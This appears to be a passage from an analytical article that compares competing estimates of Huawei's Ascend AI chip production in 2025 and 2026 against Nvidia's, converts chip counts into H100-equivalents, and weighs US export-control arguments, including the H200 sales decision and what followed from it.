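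The 950 is also easier for SMIC to make. Epoch AI estimates that its two logic dies are about 400 mm² each, compared with 665 mm² in the 910C. If defects fall at random, a process that yields 20% on the larger die would yield about 38% on the smaller one. A wafer also fits about 143 of the smaller dies instead of 80, so SMIC would get around 54 good dies per wafer instead of 16. This comparison is rough because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer version of its process.

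Reuters reported in March 2026 that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 950PRs that year, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). Two insiders said that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order them, with full-scale shipments due in the second half of the year. Epoch AI built its median estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 around that plan:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
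|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stored foreign HBM, including what smuggling saved in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

On these numbers, SemiAnalysis was wrong that total output would fall; it nearly doubled. SemiAnalysis was also wrong that Huawei could not reach one million chips without more foreign HBM, because Epoch AI's estimate would still be about 1.27 million without any smuggled memory. But it was roughly right about chips that use HBM, which come to 750,000, slightly fewer than the 805,000 in 2025. Without smuggling, there would be only 520,000 of them.

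SemiAnalysis's forecast for chips with Chinese HBM also held up: it forecast 250,000 to 300,000, and Epoch AI estimated 240,000. The match is partly luck, because Epoch AI assumed 950DTs with 96 GB of memory and SemiAnalysis assumed 910Cs with 128 GB. In gigabytes, Epoch AI's chips contain 28% to 40% less Chinese memory than SemiAnalysis forecast, partly because other Chinese designers take a share. The estimate is also not an independent test of the forecast, because Epoch AI started from SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers. It then made two assumptions about timing that together cut the resulting number of chips to a quarter.

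All of these 2026 figures are plans or estimates. The figure of 750,000 950PRs is a target, and Reuters also described a more expensive version with HBM. If the target includes that version, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice, but its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* has a lower forecast for Huawei of more than 1.06 million, over half of the 2.12 million high-end AI chips it forecasts from all Chinese vendors.

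Huawei has said little about quantities. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said Ascend chips were now outselling Nvidia's in China, but that statement did not include a unit count for the year.

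Huawei could miss its target badly and still make more chips than in 2025. If Epoch AI's estimate for chips with HBM is right, Huawei would need to make only about 55,000 950PRs to pass the 2025 total of 805,000. Without smuggled memory, it would need to make about 285,000.

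## What did the estimates mean for the US–China compute gap and for export controls?

Huawei produced about 2% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 if the US government's figure of 200,000 chips is right, and about 6% if SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 is. Nvidia was far ahead either way, so the dispute matters more for how much China could do with its own chips, and for the debate over export controls, in which both sides have relied on estimates of Huawei's output.

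### From chips to computing power

A common unit for these comparisons is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's theoretical peak speed in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) divided by that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. SemiAnalysis's figures for CloudMatrix 384 can be used to calculate this value for one 910C.

300,000 TFLOPS ÷ 384 chips ≈ 781 TFLOPS per 910C

781 TFLOPS ÷ 989 TFLOPS for an H100 ≈ 0.79 H100-equivalents

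*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the older 910B at 376 TFLOPS, or 0.38 H100-equivalents.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), assumed 4.5 million Nvidia chips in 2025, the middle of a range that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given. About 80% were Blackwells and the rest were from the older Hopper family, which includes the H100 and H200. A Blackwell B200 runs at 2,250 TFLOPS, or 2.28 H100-equivalents, so 3.6 million of them equal 8.2 million H100s. Counting each of the 900,000 Hoppers as one H100 brings the total to 9.1 million.

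| Output in 2025 | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler's ceiling, if all were 910Cs | 200,000 | 158,000 | 1.7% |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 574,000 | 6.3% |
| Nvidia | 4.5 million | 9.1 million | 100% |

The result doesn't depend much on the Nvidia assumptions. Some of the Hoppers were H20s, a weakened version for China with less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. If all the Hoppers were H20s, the higher figure for Huawei's share would rise to about 7%. If all the Blackwells ran at the 2,500 TFLOPS of the version in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, that figure would fall to a little under 6%.

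The fourfold difference between the estimates looks bigger in absolute terms. According to McGuire, the largest AI data centre operating in late 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have about the same peak speed as H100s. One year's supply of Huawei chips to China would have twice the computing power of Colossus by SemiAnalysis's estimate, and little more than half by Kessler's. Blablová and Rahman point out that dozens of Chinese developers share the supply and use much of it to run models rather than train them, so in practice nobody could have put all the chips in one place.

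### What peak speed leaves out

Comparing peak speeds overstates Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's because it doesn't account for Huawei's weaker software. In tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, a 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, although its peak speed is 79% of the H100's. If the same shortfall applies to both Ascend models, and Nvidia's newer chips come as close to their peak as the H100 does, Huawei's 6% falls to about 5%.

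A chip that does well on a speed test can still be hard to train a large model on. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia without completing a run. Software can also make a large difference, even on the same machine. In a SemiAnalysis test that Epoch AI cites, each chip in an Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (word fragments) a second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. This nearly fivefold difference is larger than the gap between the competing estimates of Huawei's output.

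Huawei compares slightly better on memory bandwidth. A 910C can move 3.2 TB of data a second to and from its memory, almost as much as an H100, while a B200 can move 8 TB. By total memory bandwidth, the 805,000 Huawei chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate equal about 7% of Nvidia's 2025 output, instead of 6%.

The effect of system size is harder to judge. Huawei links more chips together than Nvidia does, which helps with models that spread their work across many processors. Its next system, due in late 2026, is planned to link 8,192 chips. Epoch AI expects communication between distant chips in that system to be slower and less predictable than inside an Nvidia rack, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how much.

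### The forecasts

McGuire multiplied each company's expected output by the peak performance of its chips, using the roadmaps the companies published in 2025. He gave Huawei a median case and a deliberately aggressive one, with twice as many chips. Epoch AI made its estimate for 2026 in September of that year, by adding up the memory Huawei could get.

| Huawei's chips and share of Nvidia's computing power | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
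|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000; under 3% | 1 million; share not given | 2 million; 1% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000; about 5% | 2 million; 4% | 4 million; 2% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000; share not given | 1.5 million; under 4% | not given |

McGuire described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate for 2025, but SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly that number three months earlier. McGuire wrote that SemiAnalysis estimated only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025 because of a shortage of HBM. The September article gives a very similar figure, 250,000 to 300,000, for 910Cs made with Chinese memory in 2026, so McGuire probably applied it to the wrong year.

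The slip affects McGuire's median case more than his conclusion. IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips for 2025, so his aggressive case proved realistic for that year, and it still gave Huawei only about 5%. The conversion above would give 7% for 800,000 910Cs. McGuire's figure is lower, probably because he rated Nvidia's chips more highly. He put the best American chip at about five times the 910C, whereas a B200 is about three times as fast as a 910C.

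Epoch AI converts its estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 into 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share is at most 6%, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Huawei's chip count nearly doubles from 2025, but the chips' total computing power grows by only about half, because the new Ascend 950 has a lower peak speed than the 910C. McGuire saw the lower speed as a sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips, while Epoch AI attributes it to Huawei's choice of smaller dies. The two explanations could both be true, since Huawei would have less reason to shrink its dies if SMIC's yields were good.

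Epoch AI also worked out what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The gap with Nvidia is then the product of two ratios, how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei's share would be about 0.5% in 2026 and 1% in 2028. China's memory makers catch up quickly in this model, but Nvidia's chips improve fast enough to offset much of the gain. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its share would reach about 11%.

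The 1% figure leaves out the 750,000 950PRs, which do not use HBM, so it is not a forecast of Huawei's total output. Adding them, at about half an H100 each, to the chips with Chinese HBM would bring Huawei's 2026 share to roughly 2%.

All these forecasts compare Huawei with Nvidia and leave out each country's other chip designers, which add more to the US total than to China's. McGuire estimated that Google's AI chips came to 34% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, while those of Cambricon, a Chinese rival to Huawei, would come to at most 12% of Huawei's. But Chinese companies also use American chips. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million to China in 2024, and Chinese companies rent more abroad. China therefore has access to much more computing power than Huawei's chips provide, and that access depends heavily on what the US government allows.

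### SemiAnalysis's case for tighter controls

Patel and colleagues took the stockpiles as evidence that export controls work but have gaps. They wanted the US to keep foreign HBM out of China and to stop CXMT from learning to make a substitute.

In September 2025 CXMT was still not on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and Patel and colleagues urged the Trump administration to add it. But they thought listing one company would not be enough. CXMT could still buy equipment from Japanese suppliers for making the vertical connections in a memory stack, and Chinese packaging companies were preparing to do the stacking for it. They therefore wanted the controls on these steps to cover all of China.

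They also objected to the long warning buyers get, which had allowed Samsung's rush of HBM sales in December 2024. They wrote that something similar happens with chipmaking equipment, because Japan and the Netherlands often match US rules six months late or never, and Chinese factories use the delay to order years' worth of tools.

According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked the US to relax its HBM controls during trade talks but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. This supports their diagnosis, because a government short of logic dies would probably have asked for both.

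The 950PR has since weakened the case for HBM controls somewhat, because they can't directly stop a chip that doesn't use HBM. The 950PR accounts for about 43% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026. But its slow memory limits what it can do well, so the controls still hold Huawei back.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which had been the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy. It also contains a type of HBM that the US bans from export to China when sold separately.

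Officials reportedly justified the decision partly by citing Huawei's progress. Bloomberg reported that the White House had found that CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and had considered the estimate of "a few million" 910Cs for 2026. Moolenaar quoted the story in a letter to the Commerce Secretary four days after the decision.

One CloudMatrix 384 has a higher peak speed than one Nvidia NVL72 rack, but that comparison leaves out how many of each exist. The 653,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis estimated would fill about 1,700 CloudMatrix systems, with the combined peak speed of some 2,800 NVL72 racks. Nvidia's 3.6 million Blackwells would fill 50,000 racks.

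The production estimate is even harder to defend. Three million 910Cs would need 24 million HBM stacks, nearly twice the foreign stockpile, before any packaging losses. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 430,000. Even if Huawei had made three million, they would have equaled only about 10% of Nvidia's 2026 computing power.

Moolenaar made the general version of this argument in his letter for the House Select Committee on China. He wrote that Huawei's system won only by using more than five times as many chips, and that a country's total computing power is what matters in advanced AI. He quoted the line from SemiAnalysis's April article that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints", and asked for a briefing by 15 January on the evidence behind the decision. The article was useful to both sides because its main comparison made Huawei look like a rival to Nvidia, but its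 account of where the dies came from made that rivalry look hard to sustain.

The letter is less reliable on Huawei's view of itself. Moolenaar wrote that the company had been quick to present the 910C as a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips. He cited a June 2025 Reuters article, but its headline reported nearly the opposite, that Chinese state media had quoted Huawei's founder and chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, as saying the US was exaggerating Huawei's achievements in AI chips. Ren's remark may also be biased, because a company facing export controls has good reason to look weak.

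McGuire's objection was about quantity. He calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s would be more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 output.

### The case for selling

Huang has been the best-known defender of chip sales to China. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that the US is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, provided that Americans get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. He has also said restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In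 April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

Another argument, made by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in 2025, was that the US had to resume some Nvidia sales to get China to restart exports of rare-earth materials.

Much of the disagreement is about whether Huawei could replace the chips that Nvidia doesn't sell. In the short run it mostly can't. Huawei has admitted that it cannot meet demand, so blocking an Nvidia sale does not give it more chips to sell. This is why low estimates of Huawei's output support the case for tighter controls, and why the "few million" figure mattered to opponents of those controls.

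Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period and depends less on chip counts. Epoch AI thinks the controls have held Huawei back, but says they could also help it by pushing Chinese developers onto Ascends, where they find faults in Huawei's software that Huawei then fixes. Nvidia built much of its software lead this way. Epoch AI thinks the process is at an early stage, because Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

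Patel and colleagues replied that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls and would continue whatever the US sold. In their view, exports would only supply Chinese companies until domestic production caught up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a harder line and opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

SemiAnalysis accepted sales of the H20 but argued that the US should wait to sell anything better until China could ship a competitor to the H20E, an H20 with more memory, "in significant volumes". Defenders of the H200 could use this condition to argue for sales, because SemiAnalysis wrote in the same article that the 910C was arguably comparable to the H20E and that Huawei would make 653,000 910Cs that year. Patel and colleagues expected that number to collapse in 2026, but they did not say how many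 chips would count as significant.

### What happened to the H200 sales

The sales were much smaller than either side had expected. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The US government was to receive 25% of the proceeds. It had the chips pass through the US on their way to China so that it could collect this share as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

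Six months later, on 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that Washington had by then approved a wider group of buyers, which suggests that a shortage of American licences was not the main obstacle.

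Beijing was also holding back imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries of H200s under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

This caution complicates both camps' arguments. Huang's hope of keeping China on American technology requires Beijing's cooperation. McGuire had thought that China was refusing the H20 mainly as a ploy to get something better, but China kept restricting imports after the US offered the H200. Protecting Huawei and other domestic chipmakers now looks like a large part of the motive.

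Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped, but gives no unit count. At an assumed $20,000 to $40,000 per chip, the sales would be 60,000 to 120,000 chips, or 2% to 4% of the three million in McGuire's scenario.

Nvidia announced the halt on 17 November, days after Huang resigned over revelations about his private life, and has not publicly reversed it since his reinstatement on 23 November. The US has also tightened its rules on other routes. A November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

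Congress may go further. At Huang's hearing before the Senate Banking Committee, its chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The same day, Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The US government still allows H200 sales case by case, so Nvidia could in principle start shipping them again.
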